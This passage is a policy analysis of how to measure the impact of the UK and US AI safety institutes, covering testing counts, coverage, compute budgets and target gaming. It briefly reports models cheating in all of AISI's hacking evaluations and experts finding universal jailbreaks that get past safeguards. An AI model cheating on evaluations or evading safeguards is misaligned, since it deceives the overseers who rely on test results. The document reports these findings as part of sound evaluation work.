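# Indicators for Measuring the Impact of Government AI Safety Institutes

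## What AI safety institutes do and what has been proposed for judging them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The first two institutes, in the UK and the US, date from November 2023. Less than a year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) listed seven jurisdictions with such an institute or a similar body: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union. Treasuries, parliaments and outside critics now want to know what the institutes achieve, and several people have proposed indicators that might help answer this.

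### Origins, names and place in government

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate the government's work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, the month the UK held the first of a series of international summits on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

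Until the summer of 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister that July and divided the department's functions among other departments. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. Consistent with this, the Cabinet Office announced AISI's new vice-chair in September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still placed the institute in the old department.

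The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has had three names in three years. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By late October 2026 the same office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

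That office is still part of NIST, though the tie may be weaker than before. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre also lacks a permanent head. Its last one, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and NIST's director has filled in since. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

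Changes in an institute's purpose complicate comparisons of its performance over time. If governments found an institute for "safety" and later relabel it for "security" or "innovation", it may do badly on an old measure because it no longer pursues the goal being measured.

### What the institutes produce

Araujo and colleagues describe safety evaluations as central to the work of the British, American and Japanese institutes. In an evaluation, staff give a model many tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves in risky areas such as hacking and chemical and biological misuse. Some evaluations measure the model's raw capability, while others attack its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, to see whether they work. When an outside body does this before the developer releases the model, it is usually called pre-deployment testing, although AISI also tests models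 after release.

The institutes also do research and build tools. AISI studies topics such as how reliably AI systems behave as their makers intend and how people could keep control of a system that does not. It gives away much of its testing software, most notably Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect.

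The US centre leans more towards standards and guidance. In October 2026 the company Scale, in partnership with the centre, published a set of chemistry test questions to help government agencies judge a model's risk, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The centre itself has stopped reporting on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

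Advice to government is harder to observe, because most of it happens in meetings and memos. The rest of the institutes' work is international. Araujo and colleagues describe them as a bridge between governments, industry and society, and the institutes took part in an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help. The EU's AI Office plays some of the same roles, but it also regulates the whole EU AI market.

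### From a fault found to a harm averted

Evaluators of public bodies use several terms that are easy to confuse, but an example can separate them. Suppose a tester at an institute finds a prompt that gets past a new model's safeguards, so that the model explains how to break into a hospital's computers. The tester tells the company, which fixes the model before release. A criminal who would have used that prompt may fail as a result.

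The tester's salary and computing time are inputs, which the agency uses. The test and the report to the company are outputs, which the agency produces and largely controls. The repair is an outcome, a change in what someone outside the agency does. Impact is the change in final harm or benefit that would not have happened without the agency, which here means preventing an attack on the hospital that would otherwise have succeeded.

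Judging whether an institute had any impact requires considering the counterfactual, or what would have happened if it had not acted. For example, a company's own staff might have found a fault a week after the institute did. Attribution means establishing how much of a change an agency caused. If an agency cannot establish this, it can sometimes make the weaker claim of contribution, which means it was one of several causes.

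An invented example shows how much an institute's impact depends on what would have happened without it. If the unrepaired fault carried a one-in-ten chance of an attack costing £50 million, the expected loss would be £5 million. With no adjustment for the counterfactual, the institute would be credited with preventing all of it. If there was a 60% chance that the company would have found and repaired the fault in time anyway, the institute's share falls to 40%, or £2 million. If, in half of the remaining cases, the attacker would have succeeded by switching to another company's model, the share falls to £1 million. The number of faults found and fixed is the same in each case, but the impact differs and has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the institute.

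Advice presents the same problem. On 30 November, AISI's directors published a warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee that day, including its conclusion that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI when Britain hosts the group's summit in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

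The letter is an output, and the prime minister's use of it is an unusually visible outcome. It is much less clear whether the letter had anything to do with his wanting a G20 agreement. Twelve days earlier, a House of Commons committee had already asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. AISI can reasonably claim to have contributed to the case that Burnham made, but attributing that case to the letter would require knowing what he would have said without it.

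### Why the question comes up

The most obvious reason to assess the institutes is that they are publicly funded. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, and AISI receives roughly eight times as much. Funding alone would only call for the sort of accounts that any small agency produces, but the institutes attract closer questions because of how they work.

Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to hand over a model or fix a fault. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, or action when a company disagrees with the public assessment of a model's safety. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked companies to hold back new models.

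AISI can only persuade companies to fix the faults it finds, so the number of faults found (an output) is a poor measure of how many get fixed (the outcome). A regulator with the power to order repairs could also count its orders.

Much of the work also takes place out of public view. The American test reports are missing, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing it. Some critics of the centre's new link to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, in which case the centre's inputs would grow while its outputs became less trustworthy.

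Evidence of AISI's impact could also inform a decision in Britain. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was examining how its "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond as the technology develops. Whether AISI should gain legal powers is part of that debate, and what it has achieved without them is relevant to both sides.

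### Who has judged the institutes, and by what signs

The early literature mostly described the institutes. Alex Petropoulos of the think tank ICFG compared them in September 2024, and Araujo and colleagues drew on his work for a table of the institutes' activities, funding and institutional type, which are inputs and intended outputs in the terms above.

Araujo and colleagues also collected three criticisms, and each can serve as a test. Some analysts thought that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect matters such as fairness and bias. Others saw overlap with existing institutions such as standards bodies, which matters because an institute adds little if another body would have done the same work. The third criticism was that closeness to industry, however productive, might affect impartiality. If so, a high rate of accepted findings could be a bad sign, because companies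 will readily accept findings from a tester who avoids raising anything expensive.

Writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called AISI "highly effective" because it had identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, safety non-profits had adopted its tools, and it had drawn technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

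These are sensible things to look at, but the evidence cited is weaker than the verdict suggests. The evidence on vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of AISI's then parent department, and the evidence on tools comes from AISI's own blog. Only the evidence on recruitment comes from a separate body, the Civil Service Commission. Identifying a vulnerability is also only an output until someone shows that the company fixed it.

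Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to rely less on early access to models. They want it to support a domestic industry that checks AI systems, and to take up neglected research, such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. If ministers agreed, the number of models tested would reflect less and less of AISI's work.

Taylor (2026) applies a different standard in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an October magazine piece with a headline about whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credits AISI with keeping the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents, while treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. On this view, AISI's main contribution is helping the government understand AI developments, which counting tests would not measure. The Commons committee criticised the law around AISI more than AISI itself. It listed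 ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers of access and of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

The signs that these writers use, together with others that follow from the institutes' functions, fall into six families.

| Family of indicator | Typical count | Kind of evidence | In the example of the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models tested before release | Number of models, or coverage (the share of relevant models tested) | Output | The institute tested this model |
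| Terms of access | Days available before release, depth of access | Input | The tester had the model early enough to matter |
| Findings acted on | Uptake rate (the share of findings on which the recipient acted) | Outcome | The company repaired the fault |
| Tools and research adopted | Outside users of software, citations of papers | Outcome | Another evaluator runs the same test |
| Citations in policy | Mentions in laws, guidance and ministers' statements | Outcome, if the citation changed anything | A minister quotes the finding |
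| Expertise kept | Specialists hired and retained | Input | The tester is still there for the next model |

None of the six indicators measures impact. The uptake rate comes closest, but concluding that a repaired fault made a hospital safer still requires assumptions about attackers and about what the company would have done unprompted.

A formal impact framework would state which outcomes an institute seeks, how it expects them to reduce harm, and what evidence would count for or against success. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s public description of itself falls well short of that. It lists more than 100 technical staff, access to computing power, grants for outside researchers and the testing of leading models. Its stated purpose is to inform governments "so they can keep the public safe", but it gives no measure of how these resources and activities serve that purpose. NIST's *Center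 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* defines the American centre by its duty to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The closest figure to a performance measure for AISI, the dozens of vulnerabilities, comes from a department's annual report, a type of document that has its own habits and weaknesses.

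## How public bodies are measured, and how measures are gamed

Departments publish annual reports so that parliaments and finance ministries can compare departments' results with their plans. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) divides the system behind such reports into three parts: setting measurable targets in advance, monitoring performance against them, and attaching consequences to the score. The parent departments of AISI and CAISI both have such systems, but these have so far produced little information about either institute.

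### The rules in the US and Britain

In the United States, the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) requires federal agencies to write a strategic plan covering several years, an annual plan with measurable goals and an annual report on whether they met those goals. Since Congress revised the law in 2010, agencies have timed their strategic plans to presidential terms, published results on a central website and chosen a few priority goals, which senior officials review every quarter.

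Under GPRA, if an agency's work is hard to count, the White House budget office can let the agency describe in words what a minimally effective programme and a successful one would look like. An agency can also put the secret parts of its plan in a classified appendix.

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, applies the law on a large scale. In its report on fiscal 2024, the Department of Commerce (2025) assessed 23 strategic objectives, and its public website tracks more than 270 indicators. The department usually treats an indicator as "exceeded" if the result is above the target, "met" if it is between 90% and 100% of the target, and "not met" below that. Officials typically base the targets on the amount of funding the president has requested. The same report lists the founding of the US AI Safety Institute among the department's accomplishments, although founding an institute is not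 evidence of its impact.

Britain relies on administrative practice instead of a statute like GPRA. Since 2021 departments have drawn up outcome delivery plans that state their priority outcomes and how they will measure progress. For evaluation, officials use the Treasury's Magenta Book, which separates the questions of whether a policy ran as intended, what difference it made, and whether the benefits justified the cost. Departments can use a delivery plan to record that an indicator rose, but they need an evaluation to find out whether the policy caused the rise.

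### A logic model for an AI safety institute

Both systems work only if somebody has thought through how spending should lead to results. The usual tool for this is a logic model, a table or diagram that sets out each step from inputs to impact. Its most useful part is often the list of assumptions between the steps. For an AI safety institute it might look like this:

| Step | In an AI safety institute | What must be true to reach the next step |
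| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Money, specialists, computing power, access to models | Staff have the skill to test frontier models, and companies hand models over in time |
| Activities | Testing models, attacking safeguards, writing software, studying risks | The tests resemble what real users and attackers will do |
| Outputs | Reports to companies, research papers, evaluation tools, advice to ministers | Recipients believe the findings and choose to act, usually without a legal duty |
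| Early outcomes | A company repairs a fault, or a ministry changes its plans | The change lasts, and would not have happened anyway |
| Later outcomes | Fewer people get dangerous help from AI systems | Attackers do not simply switch to another model or method |
| Impact | Less harm than there would have been | (End of the chain) |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five assumptions independently has an 80% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is then about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If an auditor confirms that the institute sent a company a sound report, that settles the first two assumptions, but the chance that the work reduced harm is still only about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

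The lower rows also depend on what a government wants. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas. The two on security are supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. The other three are spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. If a CAISI evaluation persuaded a foreign ministry to buy an American model instead of a Chinese one, CAISI could count that as an outcome, but it would have no place in AISI's logic model.

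### What managers can see

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why some agencies are much harder to manage by results than others. He asked whether managers can see what their staff do all day, and whether they can see what difference the work makes. (Wilson called that difference an "outcome", so his term covers impact as well.)

Wilson called a tax office a production agency because its managers can see both the work and its results. An army at war is a craft agency, whose commanders cannot watch every soldier but can see who holds the ground. In peacetime the same army is a procedural agency, because commanders can watch the training but cannot know whether it would win a war. In a coping agency, such as a school or a diplomatic service, managers cannot properly observe either the work or its results.

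An AI safety institute is mostly a procedural agency, because its directors can watch the testers and read their reports but cannot observe an attack that never happens. One partial exception is that after a company repairs a fault, the tester can try the same prompt again to see whether it still works. This can confirm the repair, but not that it made anyone safer.

Members of parliament and journalists see less than the directors do, because they see only what the institute publishes. If an institute stops publishing, it looks to them like a coping agency.

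Wilson expected procedural agencies to manage their staff through rules about how to work, because they cannot reward results. In an institute, this would mean tracking tests completed and protocols followed. Officials can collect those figures even if the tests are poor.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Attaching consequences to a figure tends to make it less reliable. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples was police who, under pressure to cut crime, recorded serious thefts as minor ones.

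The British economist Charles Goodhart came to a similar conclusion from monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". Bevan and Hood connect Goodhart's law with the British government's failed attempt to control inflation through money supply targets.

Under Goodhart's law, a number stops being informative once it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that the work itself can get worse. Suppose companies that accept more of an institute's findings have so far tended to release safer models. If a minister then sets a target for accepted findings, that pattern may not last, as Goodhart's law suggests. Testers may also start looking for different faults in order to meet the target, which is the kind of harm Campbell's law describes.

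### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Bevan and Hood examined how such pressures affected the English National Health Service in the early 2000s. The government gave each NHS organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. The target became a key part of their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst service was reaching nearly 70%.

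The Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate at the time, then examined the response times. In accurate records, the number of responses should fall unevenly as the minutes pass, with no spike at eight minutes. But some services had a spike there, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

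The services could also influence which calls counted. The proportion of emergency calls they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules did not make clear when the clock started. Critics alleged that some services had moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would improve the average response time but make rural patients wait longer. Even an accurate time could be misleading. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, any vehicle could stop the clock, including a motorbike that could not carry the patient to hospital.

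Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood sort this behaviour into three types that scholars had already documented in Soviet industry. Under the ratchet effect, managers hold back this year because planners will base next year's target on this year's result. Under the threshold effect, performance clusters around the target because nobody gains from being far above it. Output distortion means neglecting work that the target leaves out, as in the eye clinic.

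Bevan and Hood cited studies in which 7% to 33% of organisations appeared to have gamed their figures. They suspected that the share was growing, because honest organisations learn that they are at a disadvantage if they don't game theirs too.

### How institutes could game their indicators

AI safety institutes would have similar opportunities to game measures if their funding or reputation came to depend on particular numbers. The following are possibilities, not findings about any institute.

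Staff could raise the count of models tested by running short tests on minor updates to models they already know. Each short test would count as much as a month-long test of a new system. Companies might be glad to help, since they could then tell customers that a government had examined the model.

Companies have more control than institutes over the terms of access. A company could offer three weeks of testing but supply an unfinished version of its model for the first two, or demand a veto over publication in exchange for early access. If an institute reports only how many agreements it has signed, readers won't learn about these terms.

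The uptake rate is open to output distortion. Suppose testers find ten faults, and the company is willing to repair the six that are cheap to fix but not the four whose repair would delay the model's release. If the testers report all ten, the uptake rate is 60%. If they leave out the four, or file them as "observations", the rate rises to 100% although the model is no safer.

Downloads of an institute's software go up when automated systems fetch the same package every night. An institute that funds outside researchers could also make using its tools a condition of the grant. Citations in policy may be easier still to arrange, because the officials who write policy documents can work in the same department as the institute. Among measures of expertise, the size of the technical staff depends on who counts as technical, and a low departure rate could mean that the institute has kept the people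 AI companies did not want.

### The case for keeping targets

Gaming does not prove that the health targets failed. Bevan (2009), in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. James Gubb took the opposing view that they had drawn attention away from underlying problems.

The best evidence for Bevan's side comes from the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. The shares in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were 10%, 16% and 22%. Some of the English figures were unreliable, but misreporting is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

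Patient surveys show a similar but less dramatic pattern. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients recalled a stay that short. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. If the two surveys are comparable, the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures suggested.

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, since the alternatives, such as direct orders from the centre, also have well-known problems. They suggested keeping some details of the measurement uncertain until afterwards, auditing the data independently, and sending inspectors to talk to people in person. An AI safety institute could do something similar fairly cheaply by having an auditor with security clearance choose five of the year's tests at random, read the files and ask the companies what they had changed.

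A London School of Economics summary of Bevan's research concludes that targets backed by sanctions can work when they accurately measure an important part of performance and are hard to manipulate, as with hospital waiting times. When a target is only a proxy for what matters, as in policing, gaming can make performance worse. Most of the indicators for AI safety institutes are proxies.

That is a reason to be careful about targets, but not to stop collecting the figures. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which give a reading, and tin openers, which only prompt someone to investigate. The US National Science Foundation already formally allows for both. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* contains performance goals with measurable targets and other indicators that provide context without a target. An institute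 could publish its uptake rate as an indicator without a target, so that a sudden fall would lead to questions without automatically costing anyone money.

### AISI and the survey of harmful content

AISI's former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), praised the institute but hardly measured it. In DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026, published in July (DSIT, 2026), the department's most senior official, Emran Mian, called AISI "the leading government capability in the world" in its field.

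Mian cited more than 30 models tested, access agreements with the major developers, over 100 technical staff, AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, and Inspect. The staff and agreements are inputs, and the tests and report are outputs. Only his description of Inspect as "an international reference point" concerns what people outside AISI did. He gave no figure for it and did not mention any company changing a model.

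Elsewhere in the report, DSIT assessed itself against four priority outcomes. It put AISI under "technology you can trust", alongside online safety and cyber security. The only key indicator for that outcome is the percentage of adults who tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, that they have experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. The survey covers around 50 types of harm. The figure was 63% in spring 2022, 68% in 2023 and 2024, and 66% in summer 2025.

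That number could have stayed the same however well or badly AISI performed, because a survey of what people encountered online in the previous month is not designed to detect progress against AI-assisted hacking or biological weapons. AISI does at least have no reason to game the indicator.

The mismatch may have a mundane explanation. DSIT took its indicators from official statistics and other public sources, and it would have struggled to find a suitable data series on AISI's work. The department was also updating its indicators to fit its new outcomes.

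DSIT changed those outcomes partway through the year. It started with three, in an outcome delivery plan that it agreed internally but did not publish. In December 2025, eight months into the year and after a change of ministers, it adopted four new ones, and it then reported on the whole year against the new set. For most of the year, therefore, the department was not working towards the results by which it later judged itself.

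DSIT's report puts AISI's funding and achievements under separate outcomes, with no indicator to connect cost with results. The funding, £240 million from DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026, is under "growth and prosperity". None of the ten principal risks on DSIT's register at the end of the year was about harm from advanced AI models.

### CAISI and the number of published reports

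NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* includes a performance measure for CAISI, the number of published "rapid testing and evaluation reports of frontier AI models". The Department of Commerce had planned to present performance results and plans for each bureau with the 2027 budget request, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026).

NIST gave two sets of targets because it was asking to add $16 million to CAISI's base budget of $11 million. This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's overall budget by more than half. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight reports in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve a year from 2029 to 2031. Without it, the target would be four a year at first and five from 2029. If the budgets stayed flat, both plans would cost a little over $2 million per report by 2029, so NIST seems to have set the targets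 roughly in proportion to the budget.

The measure is clear and easy to check, but it counts an output, and only the public part of it. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, would count. The total would not rise if CAISI privately tested an unreleased American model and found a serious flaw that the company then fixed.

Small numbers also make the scoring crude. Under the department's rule for 2024, seven reports against a target of eight (87.5%) would count as "not met", and nine would count as "exceeded". With seven reports, CAISI could reach the target by splitting a long one in two.

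The measure ran into a larger problem before fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Within days, the press reported that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test findings.

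On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

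If that continues, CAISI will score zero in 2027 however many models it tests. NIST may not be able to do much to change this. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the Commerce Secretary had, about six months earlier, invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI. NIST could still tell Congress about unpublished tests in a classified appendix to its performance plan, but those tests would not count towards the target, which NIST defined as a number of published reports.

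## Counting the models tested before release

Institutes most often quote how much testing they have done. In December 2025, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a total of over 30 models tested since November 2023. In May 2026, CAISI announced it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The two institutes are counting different things, so these totals do not show that CAISI does more testing than AISI on about an eighth of the budget.

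### What the two totals include

AISI counts the models it tests, and it tests them both before and after release, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on these tests and includes models released as early as 2022. AISI, which was created in 2023, can only have tested those models after release.

The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. AISI's methods range from automatically marked question sets to trials with human volunteers, and it does not use every method in every area. A model that had only answered AISI's set of about 280 biology questions would count the same in the total as one that experts had attacked for weeks.

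CAISI counts evaluations rather than models, and its total is 40. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions work both before and after release, and says that some of the models remain unreleased. It does not define what counts as one evaluation. If testers examine one model for hacking and then for biological misuse, CAISI might record one evaluation or two, so the 40 evaluations could involve 40 models or only 20.

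Adding the two totals together would also count some work twice. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. Later that year, AISI announced the results of two joint pre-deployment evaluations, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Unlike the running totals, these announcements identified the model tested and made clear that the testing took place before release.

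Another problem with cumulative totals is that they cannot fall. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, listed AISI's total among the year's ten achievements, under a heading that said the institute had tested more systems "than ever before". That is true of any running total that has grown. When AISI's parent department reported in July 2026 on the year to March, it still gave the figure as more than 30, so readers could not tell whether AISI had tested several more models since December or none. A separate figure for each year would solve this.

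### Coverage and lead time

The number of models tested is more informative when reported with coverage, the share of relevant models tested, because readers can then see how many the institute missed. Lead time is the number of days from when the institute receives a working version of a model to when the developer releases it.

Suppose developers release 12 frontier models in a year. An institute tests nine of them, five before release, and has at least two weeks' notice for three of those five.

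| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | Models tested at any time | 9 |
| Overall coverage | 9 ÷ 12 | 75% |
| Pre-release coverage | 5 ÷ 12 | 42% |
| Timely coverage | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |

The two-week threshold is arbitrary. The lead time needs to be long enough for the institute to run its tests and for the company to fix the problems they reveal, and that length will vary from model to model. Publishing the lead time for each model would let readers choose their own threshold.

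Someone also has to decide which models count toward the 12. In October 2024, AISI wrote that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general capabilities. That is a sensible way to choose what to test, but using it for the calculation would let AISI decide which models its coverage is measured against. If the institute in the example decided afterwards that the three models it never tested were not frontier models, its overall coverage would rise to 100% and its pre-release coverage to 56%. It could avoid suspicion by fixing the rule at the start of the year, for instance by including every new flagship model from a published list of companies. Models that developers never release, such as some of those CAISI has tested, would have to be reported separately.

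Low coverage can have causes outside the institute's control. In autumn 2026, a White House request interrupted AISI's early access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that US authorities wanted to test the models first. The administration later dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

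If a request like that had delayed testing of three of the five models in the example until after release, pre-release coverage would have fallen from 42% to 17%, but the count would still have been nine. Coverage therefore measures public protection better than the count does, though it is a poor measure of the institute's effort.

### Depth of testing

Two institutes with the same coverage may have done very different amounts of work. The depth of a test depends on how many risk areas it covers, how many hours staff spend on it, how much computing power they use and whether they switch off the model's safeguards.

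An institute can test a model with its safeguards on, to see what a determined user could get out of the product, or with them off, to see what the model itself can do. The second kind of test matters if someone later finds a way around the safeguards or steals the model. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. AISI can also switch off some of the developers' filters.

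Staff hours are harder to compare because the work keeps getting more difficult. AISI spent thousands of hours in its first year building its test suites. Its experts have since found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But when they looked for one that worked for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart, one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as the other. Each still adds one to the count of models tested. As safeguards improve, an institute with a fixed number of experts may have to test fewer models to maintain its standard of testing, so a falling count could partly reflect better safeguards.

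Staff also need time to check the results. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If testers record only the final scores, they may credit a model with a skill it did not use.

A test is also of little use for telling the leading models apart once they can all beat it, and the institute then has to build a harder one. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

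Outsiders cannot easily judge the depth of American testing. When CAISI announced its new agreements, Cybersecurity Dive noted that its testing standards were unclear. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House's unpublished voluntary framework concerns hacking. A model could therefore pass through it without being tested on biology. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House also declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

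### How computing budgets change the results

Computing power matters more than early test results suggested. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses more computing power the longer it continues. Testers measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they normally stop an attempt after a set number.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports how agents performed when researchers raised the token limit. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

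AISI summarises these abilities as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

Newer models benefit more than older ones from a higher token limit, so a low limit also makes progress look slower. In February 2026, using the 2.5-million-token limit, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. For models released over the past year, the later study found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months under the low limit would become about three months under the high one.

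The pattern extends beyond short hacking tasks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks, one corporate and one industrial. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. On software engineering tasks, AISI found a gain of around 25% from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But extra computing made little difference on a healthcare benchmark, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running the code they have written.

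These findings make it hard to compare test counts across years. A model tested in 2024 under a low token limit and a model tested in 2026 with 50 million tokens per task each count once, but the earlier test is more likely to have missed something the model could do. AISI acknowledged in its trends report that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

Deeper tests can also lower the count. Suppose an institute can afford 100 billion tokens a year, and its suite has 100 tasks that each model attempts ten times. If every attempt uses all the tokens allowed, the institute can test 40 models with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but only two with a limit of 50 million. In practice, many attempts would finish early, and falling prices would let the institute buy more tokens. But a minister who saw only the count would think the institute was doing far less work.

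AISI now tests models at several token limits and is trying to find the smallest one that gives an informative result. It has also released software that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. The simplest way to make results easier to compare across years would be to publish each one with its token limit and whether the model was still improving when the testers stopped it.

### Open-weight models

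An institute without an agreement with the developer cannot test an open-weight model before its release. It has to wait until the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it.

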